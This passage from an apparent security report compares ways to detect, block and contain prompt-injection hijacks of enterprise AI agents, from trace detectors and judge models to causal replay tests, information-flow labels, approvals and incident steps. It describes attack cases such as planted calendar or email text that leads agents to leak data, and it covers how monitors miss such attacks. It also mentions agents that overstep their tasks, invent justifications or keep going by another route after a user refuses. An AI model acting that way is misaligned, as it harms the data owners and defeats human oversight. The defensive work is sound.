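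The ordinary sales run would set off two of these three alerts, because the hospital buyer may be a new contact and the reply follows a stranger's message. Most other enquiries would set them off too. The company could narrow the rule to emails sent to an address other than the one on the enquiry, but that would miss a leak to an attacker who had sent the enquiry. Heavy query volume exposed the agent at WorkOS, and a limit on bulk queries would probably catch an agent that overwrites every customer's contact details. The limit would miss an agent that copies one confidential support ticket.

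Rules work much better when they use data that outsiders can't write. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) simulated agents that handle tickets and alerts for a computer network. With no defence, three small models chose an unsafe action in 82.5% of 240 attack cases. A rule that banned configuration changes cut this to 5%, but also blocked every change the company had approved. Another rule looked up each change in a trusted approval record and compared the device, the patch and the maintenance window. It allowed no unsafe actions and let all approved changes through.

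The result depends on attackers being unable to alter the approval record. The test also covered only single actions, not long chains. Many actions in business software, such as writing each sentence of a sales email, have no approval record.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) argues that a record of a blocked, unauthorised action is a firmer signal than a probability that some text is malicious. The record is firm evidence that the agent attempted the action, but it doesn't establish why. Agents also overstep their tasks when nobody is attacking them, so the analyst still has to look for the text that prompted the action.

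### Comparison with usual behaviour

An agent that processes purchase requests tends to call the same tools in much the same order. Some detectors learn this pattern from past runs and flag a new run that departs from it. They may measure volumes, such as the number of calls, or track which tool follows which. Most published versions score a run after it has finished.

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector that uses each tool's inputs, outputs and place in the sequence. It gets these from a gateway, a program between the agent and its tools, so it doesn't need the agent's instructions or reasoning. The detector learns from past runs which tools normally come before others, and divides each run into short units. A language model then summarises the conditions under which each unit occurs. The detector flags a new run if it contains an unfamiliar unit, or a familiar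 one under the wrong conditions. In the paper's clinic example, a complaint of foot pain shouldn't lead to the ear, nose and throat department.

In a test on a simulated procurement agent for a car manufacturer, TraceAegis caught 93.3% of abnormal runs with the model that performed best there, and 94.0% of its alarms were correct. About half of the test runs were abnormal, so these figures imply a false-positive rate of about 6%, or about 6,000 false alarms in 100,000 harmless runs.

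No published evaluation appears to use logs from Salesforce, ServiceNow or Microsoft 365. The closest is a test that Liu and colleagues ran at a technology company, using gateway logs from a working agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. The company's own testers planted attacks, and TraceAegis caught 132 of the 140 that changed the agent's usual sequence of steps. In one such attack, the agent wrote its report before it had verified its findings. The published result doesn't cover false alarms during ordinary work, so a company can't use it to estimate its analysts' workload.

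Other results suggest the workload could be heavy. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) cites a detector that read OpenTelemetry records, the format Microsoft's Agent 365 uses, and had a 66.7% false-positive rate on harmless data. It also notes that TraceAegis needs labelled templates for each kind of task, which a company with dozens of agents would have to prepare and maintain.

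New tools can also cause false alarms. Abbasi and colleagues trained a small sequence model on AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 artificial agent runs. The model flagged 4.5% of harmless runs when it recognized all the tools, but 73.7% when the researchers hid every tool's name. Hiding some names during training kept the rate between 5.3% and 7.0%. Without that precaution, a software update that adds tools to a connector could cause many false alarms for analysts.

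A detector may also fail on another company's agents. Detectors are usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random hijacked run above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. The detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained on AgentDrift scored between 0.47 and 0.52 on AgentDojo. One of them had scored 0.999 on AgentDrift itself because it had learned the phrasing of the artificial runs rather than what a hijack looks like.

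Even a well-trained detector of this kind may miss a hijack that uses the usual tools in the usual order, such as one that leaks the late-payment note in the sales run.

### A second model as judge

A second language model can compare an agent's actions with its task. AlignmentCheck, part of Meta's LlamaFirewall software, reads the user's request and the agent's tool calls so far, then checks whether the latest call serves a goal the user didn't set. It doesn't read what the tools returned, which keeps planted text out of the monitor's context unless a hijacked agent copies some of it into a later call.

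Abbasi and colleagues ran AlignmentCheck on finished runs from AgentDojo, using two models. With Llama 3.3 70B, it flagged 90.0% of hijacked runs and 17.3% of harmless ones. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 88.3% and 3.8%. If 2% of runs were hijacked, 9.6% of the Llama version's alarms and 32% of the Claude version's would be real. In the earlier example, where one run in 10,000 is hijacked, the Claude version would raise about 3,800 alarms a day, of which fewer than nine would be real.

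The Claude version did much worse on AgentDrift, where it flagged 31.3% of harmless runs. AgentDrift deliberately includes harmless runs that resemble attacks, and these may have caused many of the false alarms. Such runs also occur in business software, because some legitimate requests are unusual. Abbasi and colleagues advise companies to check a detector's threshold on their own traffic before trusting its alarms.

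AlignmentCheck's one clear advantage over the trained detectors was that it worked on runs from a benchmark it had never trained on. But Meta had already evaluated AlignmentCheck's instructions on AgentDojo, so the monitor's score on that benchmark may overstate how well it detects attacks.

In the network simulation by Shayoni and colleagues, a second model that judged actions without seeing the outside text reduced unsafe actions from 82.5% to 10% of attacks. The simpler check against approval records did better.

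Other detectors check the incoming text instead of the agent's actions. *CAITLYN* (2026) found that language models used this way caught every attack in the AgentDojo test with no false positives, but only 50.0% and 63.2% of attacks in two harder tests. Simple pattern matching took less than a millisecond but caught very few attacks.

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) recommends measuring the false positives of a planted-text detector on the agent's own tool outputs, then calculating how many tasks they would block. The detector's false positive rate on ordinary prose doesn't predict its rate on tool outputs, because the format of the text alone can change the rate. Two detectors designed for agents, Horizon-Labs and Wolf Defender, kept false positives near zero on both agent benchmarks in the study and caught more than 70% of the planted text.

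Any monitor that judges an agent's actions needs a clear statement of the agent's task. An employee's request may supply one, but an agent that starts whenever an email arrives has only its designer's general instructions, and many harmful actions could plausibly fit those.

### AttriGuard: removing the text's influence

A causal test checks whether the agent would still take an action if it could use outside text as information but not follow instructions in it. For example, an agent told to process an enquiry should still search for the customer, because that search is part of the task. But it should no longer try to email the whole customer list if a planted instruction prompted that attempt.

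He and colleagues define the effect of the outside text on a tool call *c* as

log *p*(*c* | original text) − log *p*(*c* | text stripped of its control),

where *p* is the probability that the agent makes the call. A large value means that the text is driving the action. Companies usually can't see these probabilities in a commercial model, so AttriGuard estimates the effect by running the step again:

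1. The agent proposes a tool call, and AttriGuard holds it.
2. Another model rewrites everything the tools have returned. It turns structured data into ordinary sentences, and commands into statements about what the text requests. A stricter setting also weakens the reasons the text gives for an action.
3. The agent chooses its next step again. It sees the same user request and the same earlier actions, but the rewritten text.
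4. AttriGuard looks for the held call among the new proposals. If the tool and its inputs match, the call passes. If only the tool matches, another model judges whether the call still fits the user's task.
5. The platform carries out a call that passes. Otherwise the agent receives an empty result with a warning, and continues with the original task.

AttriGuard keeps the earlier actions fixed because two runs of the same agent can take different actions for harmless reasons. A simpler design, which gives the agent only the rewritten text throughout, completes fewer harmless tasks because rewriting loses details the agent needs. In tests with GPT-4.1-mini, it completed 61.76% of these tasks, compared with 70.59% for AttriGuard.

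The main tests used four kinds of attack on four models in AgentDojo, with 92 harmless tasks and 882 attack cases. Without a defense, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B carried out some attacks more than 75% of the time in the Slack and travel tasks. With AttriGuard, the attack success rate fell to zero or nearly zero on every model. The clearest drop in normal work was on travel tasks with Llama 3.3 70B, where completion fell by roughly 20%. Those tasks can take up to 18 tool calls, and every legitimate call has to pass AttriGuard's test.

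### AgentSentry: cutting out the instructions

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSentry*, also rerun the agent's next step, but they remove only the passages that appear to direct it:

1. When a tool returns outside text, AgentSentry saves the state of the run before the agent acts on it.
2. It has the agent propose its next action in response to the user's request. None of these replays carries out any action.
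3. It replays the step with a fixed diagnostic question in place of the request. The model has to say whether the text is trying to direct the agent, quote the passages that do so, and name the action they would cause.
4. It cuts those passages and keeps the rest of the text.
5. It repeats both replays with the cleaned text and compares the results.

Let *a* be the action the agent proposed for the user, *m* the action the diagnostic question exposed, and *p* the share of replays in which an action appears. AgentSentry calculates

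*L* = *p*(*a* | request, original text) − *p*(*a* | request, cleaned text)

*M* = *p*(*m* | question, original text) − *p*(*m* | question, cleaned text)

and flags the step when both are above zero. The published tests ran each replay once, so both values were either 0 or 1. AgentSentry also looks for a gradual shift over three successive tool results, and for a later action that matches one it exposed earlier. After a flag, the agent continues from the cleaned text instead of stopping.

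In one test, a user asked an agent to arrange a lunch, and an attacker had planted text in a calendar entry to make the agent forward the user's email. The diagnostic question exposed this aim immediately. But the agent's first two actions were looking up a contact and creating the event, which it also proposed when given the cleaned text, so AgentSentry allowed them. The agent then proposed reading the unread email. It didn't propose this with the cleaned text, so AgentSentry blocked the action. The agent finished arranging the lunch without reading or forwarding the email.

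The main test covered 949 attack cases and 97 harmless tasks for each of three models. The table compares its results with AttriGuard's, and each pair of figures lists the undefended agent first. Attack success is averaged over the kinds of attack in each study, and the times are for tasks under attack.

| Defence and model | Attack success | Harmless tasks completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
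| AttriGuard, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.89% → 0% | 57.61% → 67.39% | 11.5 → 32.4 s |
| AttriGuard, Llama 3.3 70B | 15.48% → 0% | 59.78% → 54.35% | 14.2 → 41.2 s |
| AgentSentry, GPT-4o | 26.17% → 0% | 78.35% → 76.29% | – |
| AgentSentry, GPT-3.5-turbo | 38.93% → 0% | 72.16% → 75.26% | – |
| AgentSentry, Qwen3-Max | 33.22% → 0% | 85.57% → 80.41% | 26.4 → 50.1 s |

In the first row, the agent completed 62 harmless tasks with the defence and 53 without it. It would be odd for a defence to make an agent better at harmless work, and some of the difference is probably variation between runs. Both defences roughly double the text the model processes, which largely determines the price of a run. AttriGuard raised Llama's input from 22,770 tokens (word fragments) to 45,419, and AgentSentry raised Qwen3-Max's total from 13,797 to 27,480. On harmless tasks, AgentSentry multiplied the total by 2.5.

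None of the 949 attacks in the test succeeded, but the true success rate for similar attacks could be as high as 0.39%. AgentSentry did less well on longer workflows, where the planted text might take effect many steps after the agent read it. In these workflows, 11 of 96 attacks succeeded, and AgentSentry intervened in 9 of 96 harmless runs. Zhang and colleagues also tested it on OpenClaw, software for running personal agents, using invented emails, files and calendars. AgentSentry raised an alarm in 113 of 120 attacked workflows and 2 of 60 harmless ones.

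### The detectors compared on the same tasks

Zhang and colleagues ran several other defences on the same AgentDojo tasks. The ranges below cover the three models they used. A false positive is a harmless task in which the defence intervened. Task Shield is another system that checks each action against the user's goal.

| Defence | Method | Average attack success | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
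| None | – | 26.2–38.9% | 0% |
| DeBERTa classifier | Scans incoming text | 9.8–17.9% | 60.8–64.9% |
| TraceAegis | Usual behaviour | 1.9–2.8% | 34.0–36.1% |
| Task Shield | Checks actions against the task | 4.9–6.7% | 10.3–22.7% |
| AttriGuard | Causal test | 1.5–7.3% | 20.6–25.8% |
| AgentSentry | Causal test | 0% | 2.1–5.2% |

AttriGuard looks much weaker here than in its developers' own tests, where the average attack success rate was zero. The two studies used different models and different versions of AgentDojo, and He and colleagues excluded 62 attack cases that their method doesn't try to stop. Zhang and colleagues also had more reason to tune their own system than a competitor's. Each team found its own defence offered the best balance, so a test by a third group would be more convincing than either.

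TraceAegis had a far higher false-positive rate on AgentDojo than in the procurement test, probably because AgentDojo's tasks vary widely, while a procurement process follows set steps. A company might reasonably use this method for an agent with one narrow job and avoid it for a general assistant.

Even at its lowest false-positive rate, 2.06%, AgentSentry would intervene in about 2,060 of 100,000 harmless runs. That estimate is based on only 2 interventions in 97 tasks, so the true rate could be anywhere from 0.25% to 7.25%. Most of these interventions may do little damage because the agent keeps working, but an analyst couldn't investigate them all.

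Both causal tests work less well when the user has asked the agent to follow outside text. The more authority a task gives to a customer's email, the less extra influence an attacker needs, and the more a harmful action looks like part of the job. The tests can also miss altered data in a tool call that the task needed anyway, because removing instructions doesn't check whether the data is correct.

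AttriGuard also leaves a business assistant's answers unchecked because it examines only tool calls. In EchoLeak, the data left through an image in Copilot's answer, which AttriGuard would have passed on to the user untested.

Attackers who adapt can defeat published detectors, so the detection rates in these studies are best treated as upper bounds.

### Alerting after a run or blocking before a call

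A detector that works after a run can read the whole log and doesn't have to work quickly. A false alarm takes an analyst a few minutes to check, and the user never notices it. But this kind of detector can't prevent an attack. Abbasi and colleagues report that a detector caught 90% of hijacks, meaning that it identified them afterwards.

That may be too late for a short chain. An agent needs only two calls to read a confidential record and email it to a stranger, and the undefended runs in the table above took 11 to 26 seconds on average. An analyst who opened the alert a minute later would find the email already sent. The log may arrive even later, since Salesforce's session data can take about an hour to appear.

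An alert is more useful when the harm is delayed. If a hijacked agent changes a supplier's bank details on Monday and the company pays its suppliers on Friday, the analyst has four days to reverse the change.

Blocking a call prevents the harm, but it has to happen before the call runs, with less information than is available afterward. Each false positive interrupts somebody's work, and the chance of an interruption grows with the number of calls in a run. If a detector wrongly blocks 1% of harmless calls, and its errors are independent, a harmless run of 20 calls has an 18% chance of being interrupted. A detector that is accurate on individual calls could therefore still interrupt users more often than they will tolerate.

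How a defense responds to an alarm greatly affects whether the user's task gets completed. In a set of 560 attacked tasks, AgentSentry completed the user's task in 92.32% of cases by continuing from the cleaned text. A version that ended the run at the first alarm completed only 55.36%. No attack succeeded against either version. He et al. suggest another way to avoid ending the run, which is to ask the user to confirm a flagged call, provided that the user isn't the attacker.

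A company could apply fixed rules to every call and hold a call for a causal test, which takes the most computation, only if the call would send data out or change a record. Reading a confidential record does no harm until the agent does something with it. If the software can display images or links from outside, the company would also have to treat the agent's final answer as an outbound action.

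It could also place two detectors in series, as in *ADR*, where one model sorts cases and another examines them more closely. Suppose each detector catches 95% of hijacks and has a 1% false-positive rate. If their errors were independent, the pair would catch 0.95² ≈ 90% of hijacks, with a false-positive rate of 0.01² = 0.01%. But the same unusual, harmless runs would probably set off both detectors, so the false-positive rate would fall by less than this.

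### What to check first after an alarm

The analyst should begin by comparing the task the agent received with the tools it used. AppOmni, which sells a monitor called AgentGuard that looks for mismatches between the two, says this comparison is usually quick. In its ServiceNow test, categorising a support ticket didn't require a second agent or the contents of another ticket, and an analyst could see that without reading the planted text.

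If a tool doesn't fit the task, the analyst should next check whether the call succeeded, because detectors also flag attacks that fail. AlignmentCheck flagged 21.2% of the unsuccessful attacks in AgentDojo with Llama and 6.3% with Claude Sonnet 5.5. If the call succeeded and the agent is still running, the analyst should suspend the agent before investigating further, because the planted text remains in its context and could prompt more actions.

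A hijacked agent can call only the expected tools, so the analyst also has to read the inputs to any call that sent data or changed a record, starting with the recipient, the amount or the record's identifier. For emails, this includes the body, because a message to the right recipient can still contain confidential text.

Next, the analyst should trace the suspicious call back to the outside text the agent read before making it, and find out who wrote that text. The analyst should also urgently search for other runs that read the same text, since a shared document or help article may have reached hundreds of them, and save a copy of the text before anyone deletes it.

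He and colleagues warn that a compromised model can invent a convincing reason for a harmful action, so an analyst who asks the agent for an explanation still needs to check the log. If the alarm turns out to be false, the analyst should record which rule or score caused it. One routine task may cause hundreds of alarms a day, and correcting the detector for that task could save more work than checking each alarm faster.

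## How permissions, approvals and data separation limit the damage

Some hijacked runs will get past any detector, or finish before anyone reads the alert. A company can also limit what a hijacked agent can do by narrowing its permissions, requiring a person to approve certain actions, or controlling which data may reach which tool. These measures can work even when the model fails to detect the attack, but they all take time or make the agent less useful.

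### Narrower permissions and smaller teams

| Measure | Step it interrupts | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Access only to the records and tools a task needs | The agent uses unrelated data or actions | Somebody has to define each task and update the settings when it changes |
| Tokens that expire within minutes or hours | A thief reuses a stolen token | Long jobs have to obtain new tokens |
| A separate identity for each agent | One compromised account opens other agents' data | More accounts to create, review and remove |
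| Small teams of agents | A misled agent brings in a more powerful one | Agents can't hand work to each other as freely |
| Caps on records, messages or money | The damage grows within a run or across runs | Large legitimate jobs need an exception |
| Approved recipients and restricted outside links | Data leaves the tenant | New contacts and useful links take extra steps |

Narrow permissions limit what a hijacked agent can do more than they prevent hijacking. Paul and Nandy gave each agent in their six-agent finance system only the tools for its role, and enforced the limit outside the agent's instructions. This stopped every attempt they observed to gain extra privileges, and added no delay. But planted text in tool results still made agents overstep their scope in 34% of attempts, down from 43%, and the rate for attacks through messages between agents stayed at 31%.

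Short-lived tokens help mainly against theft. If a token lasts an hour and a thief is equally likely to take it at any moment, the thief has 30 minutes on average to use it. The benefit largely disappears if the thief also takes a stored credential that can renew the token. Short-lived tokens do little against planted text, because a hijacked agent already holds a valid token and can finish the attack in seconds.

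The argument for giving each agent its own account is based more on reasoning than on tests. If five agents share one service account, that account needs every permission that any of them uses, and disabling it stops all five. Separate accounts avoid both problems, as long as nobody copies the shared account's permissions to each new one.

After its ServiceNow test, AppOmni advised customers to put agents into separate teams that each do one job, so an agent that reads tickets can't call on one that edits records. At ServiceNow's default limit, a team of two has at most 40 tools, compared with 100 for a team of five. AppOmni acknowledges that a hijacked agent could still do whatever its remaining teammates can, and it reports no results for the same attack on agents separated this way.

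Agents that have to work together can check each other's messages. In Paul and Nandy's system, signing each message and recording which agents had contributed to it cut the success rate of attacks between agents from 31% to 2.8%. The researchers then added role limits, filters and an anomaly detector, and report that the overall attack success rate fell from 31.2% to 4.2%, although their rates for the separate categories average about 3.2%. The checks added 225 milliseconds to a workflow that took 4.8 seconds. Attackers who adapt could succeed more often than these rates, with or without the defenses.

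A cap on how many records an agent may change works whatever the agent's reason for acting. If an agent may change at most *m* records per run and an attacker hijacks *k* runs, the attacker can change at most *mk* records. A limit of ten customer contacts per run would have stopped the Einstein attack at the tenth contact, but an attacker who hijacked 100 runs could still change 1,000 contacts. The company therefore needs a daily cap too, and the agent must not be able to edit either cap.

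Restrictions on recipients and links can block the last step of a data theft, when the data is sent out. A list of approved addresses works only if the software enforces it correctly, as the SalesBleed flaw showed. Blocking all remote images is simpler and would have prevented several published attacks from sending data out through images, though it makes answers less convenient. It would not have stopped PipeLeak, which used email.

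### What human approval catches

Approval comes just before an action takes effect, so it could stop almost any harmful chain if the approver recognised the problem. AppOmni recommends supervised mode for tools that create, read, change or delete records or send email.

People missed most of the dangerous actions in a test described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with a coding agent and put a clearly dangerous command in one permission prompt per session. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

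Anthropic sells the coding agent, and it published the test while announcing that the automatic check would replace approval prompts by default. The testers weren't risking their own code or customers, so employees might be more careful than they were. Anthropic gives no comparable figure for how often its check blocks harmless commands, which would matter to a company that faces few attacks.

In ordinary use, Anthropic's customers approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of those commands are probably safe. But the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, which suggests that people do engage when they see the whole job. Asking people to approve plans instead of single actions may therefore help against a hijack, but only if software then holds the agent to the plan, because the agent may read the attacker's text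 after the person has approved the plan.

People also approve actions that go beyond the assigned task when the prompts are clear. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned tasks. Every prompt explained the action in plain language. Participants who decided on each action individually approved 40.3% of those seven. About 88% let the assistant call an airport, and about 35% let it read private messages or recent bank transactions.

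Another group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they saw. The rules blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than deciding on each action. Rules set by an administrator, who can choose "never" for a whole department, might work better, but Yan didn't test that.

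Yan's participants caught far more than Anthropic's testers did, perhaps partly because nearly two in five of the actions Yan's group saw were excessive. Anthropic hid one dangerous command among routine ones, which is closer to conditions in a workplace where hijacks are rare.

Many real approval prompts also give the approver too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them the user had approved everything automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on files.

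An approval prompt in business software that says only "update contact" has the same fault. The approver needs to see the old and new values, the recipient, the full message, and whether the content came from outside. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also suggests showing whether the action can be undone. In one of its interviews, a user had refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route. A refusal should therefore block the outcome, such as any email to the refused address, not just one tool call.

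### Labels on data, and a check outside the model

Information-flow control interrupts the step between reading outside text and acting on it. In a typical design:

1. Software attaches a label to everything a tool returns. The label states whether an outsider could have written the data and who may read it.
2. When the model produces something new, the software combines the labels of everything in the model's context, because nobody can reliably tell which parts influenced the output.
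3. Before a tool call runs, ordinary software compares the labels on the call and its inputs with the company's policy.
4. The software runs the call, blocks it or asks a person. The model can't change the labels or the policy.

Suppose *z* depends on *x* and *y*, and *R* is the set of people who may read each item. Then

*R*(*z*) = *R*(*x*) ∩ *R*(*y*),

and *z* is trusted only if *x* and *y* are both trusted. In the sales run, the labels might be:

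| Data | Trusted? | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital buyer's message | No | Sales staff and the buyer |
| Note about the late payment | Yes | Sales staff |
| Reply written with both in context | No | Sales staff |

The ordinary access checks would have allowed the reply, but the policy blocks it because the buyer isn't among its permitted readers. But the policy would also block an honest quote that never mentioned the late payment, because the model had the note in its context when it wrote the quote.

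Two systems from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, reduce this problem by keeping outside text away from the model that plans the work. CaMeL comes from Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues. FIDES is the work of Microsoft researchers, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. Both use an idea of Willison's called the dual-LLM pattern. Asked to summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague, such a system can work as follows:

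1. The planning model requests the emails.
2. The software stores them in a variable, a named container, and shows the planner only the name.
3. A separate "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the emails and writes the summary into another variable.
4. The planner sends the contents of that variable to the colleague, without having read them.

Planted text can distort the summary, but it can't choose the recipient or add a tool call. In CaMeL, nothing a tool returns can change the plan. FIDES lets the planner open a variable, but this makes the planner's context untrusted, which restricts what the planner may do next. A policy can also let the planner use a limited answer from the quarantined model, such as yes or no, because one bit is too small to hold an instruction.

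Under the two main rules in FIDES, an agent may take a consequential action only in a trusted context and may send data only to people who are allowed to read it. For some tools, meeting either condition is enough. If a company required a trusted recipient for every email, its sales agent could write to an existing customer at the address in the company's records, but would need a person's approval to reply to an address from the web form.

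### Security and completed tasks

On AgentDojo, planted text hijacked an undefended GPT-4o agent 152 times in Costa and colleagues' tests. With FIDES and its policies, the number fell to zero. FIDES without the policies still allowed 21, because the planner could open a variable and carry on as normal. The cost appears in the share of harmless tasks completed:

| Kind of task | No defence | Policies on an ordinary agent | FIDES with policies |
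|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Some tasks failed by design. Many banking tasks required the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the policy forbids when an outsider could have written the file. Other tasks failed because the model made mistakes with variables, and a stronger model, o1, raised completion on travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

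CaMeL also stopped every attack when Wen and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o-mini, but it completed only 29.97% of harmless tasks, compared with 63.54% for an undefended agent. They were comparing it with their own system, AgentSys, and a small model may be bad at CaMeL's style of planning, so CaMeL can probably do better than this.

AgentSys gives up the strict guarantee to keep the agent more useful. Before a temporary worker agent reads the outside text, the main agent states which fields it needs, such as a name and an email address. The worker returns only structured data. If it requests a further action that could have side effects, a model that hasn't seen the outside text checks the request. Attacks succeeded 0.78% of the time, and AgentSys completed 64.36% of harmless tasks, about the same as the undefended agent. It used roughly four times as many tokens as the undefended agent, while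 CaMeL used more than seven times as many.

Attackers can put instructions in the fields, such as one meant for a name. When Wen and colleagues used another model to refine the attacks repeatedly, the success rate rose to 2.06% overall and 6.94% on banking tasks.

Stopping every attack in the AgentDojo benchmark is weaker evidence that a defence works than it was in 2025. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports that every model it tested resisted all 105 AgentDojo attacks even with policy enforcement switched off. It also notes that OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, consistently got around GPT-5.5's defences, so the AgentDojo results reflect outdated attacks more than a solved problem. The paper's own system lets an agent keep using tools after it has read outside text, but uses labels to restrict which ones.

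Newer work also tries to help an agent recover after the policy blocks it. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes software that offers the agent options when a call is blocked, such as cleaning the data, getting approval for that exact call, or reading the text in a disposable copy of the agent. Before running a call, the software also works out which labels the call would produce. This matters for a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it in one step, because checking only the labels already present would find nothing confidential before the tool runs.

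APPA completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, and no attacks succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. The true success rate for similar attacks could be as high as 0.23%. These figures come from benchmarks, including simulated enterprise workflows. A company with messier data would have to label that data before expecting similar results.

### Harm that passes the checks

False content in a permitted reply is the clearest remaining problem. If a supplier's email contains a false bank account number, an agent can summarise the email accurately for the finance team without breaking any rule about data flow. Costa and colleagues reported zero successful attacks, but they didn't count attacks that only altered text in this way. The recipient needs to see that the number came from outside and check it against a trusted source before paying.

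Kravchenko and colleagues point out that even when an answer is limited to a few permitted options, a misled copy of the agent can choose a false one. If the question is whether an invoice is genuine, a single false "yes" may be enough for the attack to succeed.

An agent's actions can also leak information. If it emails one person when a deal is large and another when it is small, an observer can infer which it is without reading any confidential field. FIDES doesn't prevent this, because blocking every such signal would stop most useful work.

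Labels can be wrong as well. An employee who copies a stranger's message into an internal note may give untrusted text a trusted label, and a platform that doesn't store each field's author can't label the field correctly. The guarantees also assume an honest user. In BodySnatcher, the attacker's commands would have carried a trusted label because they appeared to come from an administrator.

### The case for autonomy

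Approvals reduce the time a company saves by using an agent. If a sales agent handles 500 enquiries a day and each needs a 30-second approval, somebody spends more than four hours a day on approvals. An agent that works overnight may have to wait until morning. Anthropic reports that business users of its automatic check submit about 25% more code changes than others, although busier developers may be more likely to choose it.

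Narrow access also has drawbacks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls isolating an agent's tools safe but "high-maintenance", because somebody has to configure each new capability. People turn off controls that are too tiresome. A quarter of interactive sessions with Anthropic's coding agent start in a mode that skips all permission prompts.

Some evidence suggests that more autonomy can coincide with less harm. Among coding sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users chose their own mode, and the sample covered only flagged sessions, so the difference may partly reflect differences in the users and their tasks.

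The case for autonomy is stronger with information-flow control, because it can show that many actions need no approval. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) counted the approvals that different designs needed on AgentDojo with the o3-mini model. Their design, Prudentia, gives the planner information about the labels and policies so that the planner can avoid blocked actions.

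| Design | Approvals across completed tasks | Tasks completed with no approval |
|---|---|---|
| Approval for every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policies | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

Prudentia can also prompt a person to vouch for a piece of outside text. If an email contains ten legitimate tasks, the person reads it once instead of approving ten actions. But if the person misses a planted instruction, vouching for the email approves that instruction too. Kolluri and colleagues assume that the reviewer always stops an attack, although Anthropic's testers usually failed to do so.

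Autonomy is therefore most justified for work where mistakes are easy to reverse, such as sorting tickets or drafting replies. Fewer approval prompts for that work would also leave people more attention for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders.

### Containing a hijack

The order in which a company responds to a confirmed hijack matters because a hasty clean-up can destroy evidence. The sequence below broadly follows the general incident guidance of NIST, the US standards institute, which recommends containing an incident before removing its cause and recovering.

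1. **Stop the agent.** Disable it instead of deleting it, so that its settings survive. Cancel its scheduled runs, queued messages and automatic retries, and stop any agents to which it has passed work.
2. **Revoke tokens.** Cut off the agent's connectors and end its sessions. If the attacker had an account or a credential, also look for new agents, users and application secrets, because these can keep working after the original token dies.
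3. **Preserve logs.** Export them before the retention period ends, and save copies of the planted text, the agent's instructions and its stored memory.
4. **Find every run that read the planted text.** Then add every run that read a record, message or memory entry written by one of those runs, and repeat until the search finds no more. Otherwise the company may miss an agent that read only a colleague's summary of the attack.
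5. **Clear stored memory.** Delete entries from the affected runs, and remove the planted text from the ticket, mailbox or document where it arrived, so that neither can redirect a later run.
6. **Reverse changed records.** If a field still holds the agent's value, restore the earlier one. If an employee has changed it since, a person has to decide. Correct any copies in other systems, and contact the bank or customer about payments and messages that have already gone.

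Before restarting the agent, the company needs to remove at least one of the permissions or outbound channels that the attack used. Otherwise, the next message could hijack the agent in the same way.

### Who is responsible

Providers and customers control different parts of the system. Only the provider can repair a faulty link filter, check identities properly across every tenant, or record who wrote each field. Only the customer knows whether its ticket agent needs to send email and which employee should approve a refund. Chu argues that a control at one layer can't detect an attack confined to another. That applies here because a customer's careful settings won't fix a provider's broken login check, and a customer that gives every agent an administrator's role is unprotected even on a sound platform.

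The two sides disagree about default settings, as in the Now Assist and PipeLeak cases. Customers can reasonably be held responsible for risks they choose to take, but a provider should at least make the safer setting the default and explain what changes when a customer loosens it.

Government guidance is mostly written for organisations that adopt agents. On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) and partner agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK released *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*. TechInformed lists the guidance's five areas of risk as privileges, design and configuration, behaviour, structure and accountability. According to Daily Security Review's *Five Intelligence Agencies Agree*, the guidance supports giving an agent only the permissions each task needs and requiring a person's approval before the agent contacts outsiders, changes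 financial records or deletes data.

OWASP's list for agentic applications includes a similar principle, least agency. NIST's general catalogue of security controls has long included least privilege and separation of duties, under which no single account can both request and approve a payment. For example, an agent that creates a supplier record shouldn't also be able to approve that supplier's first invoice.
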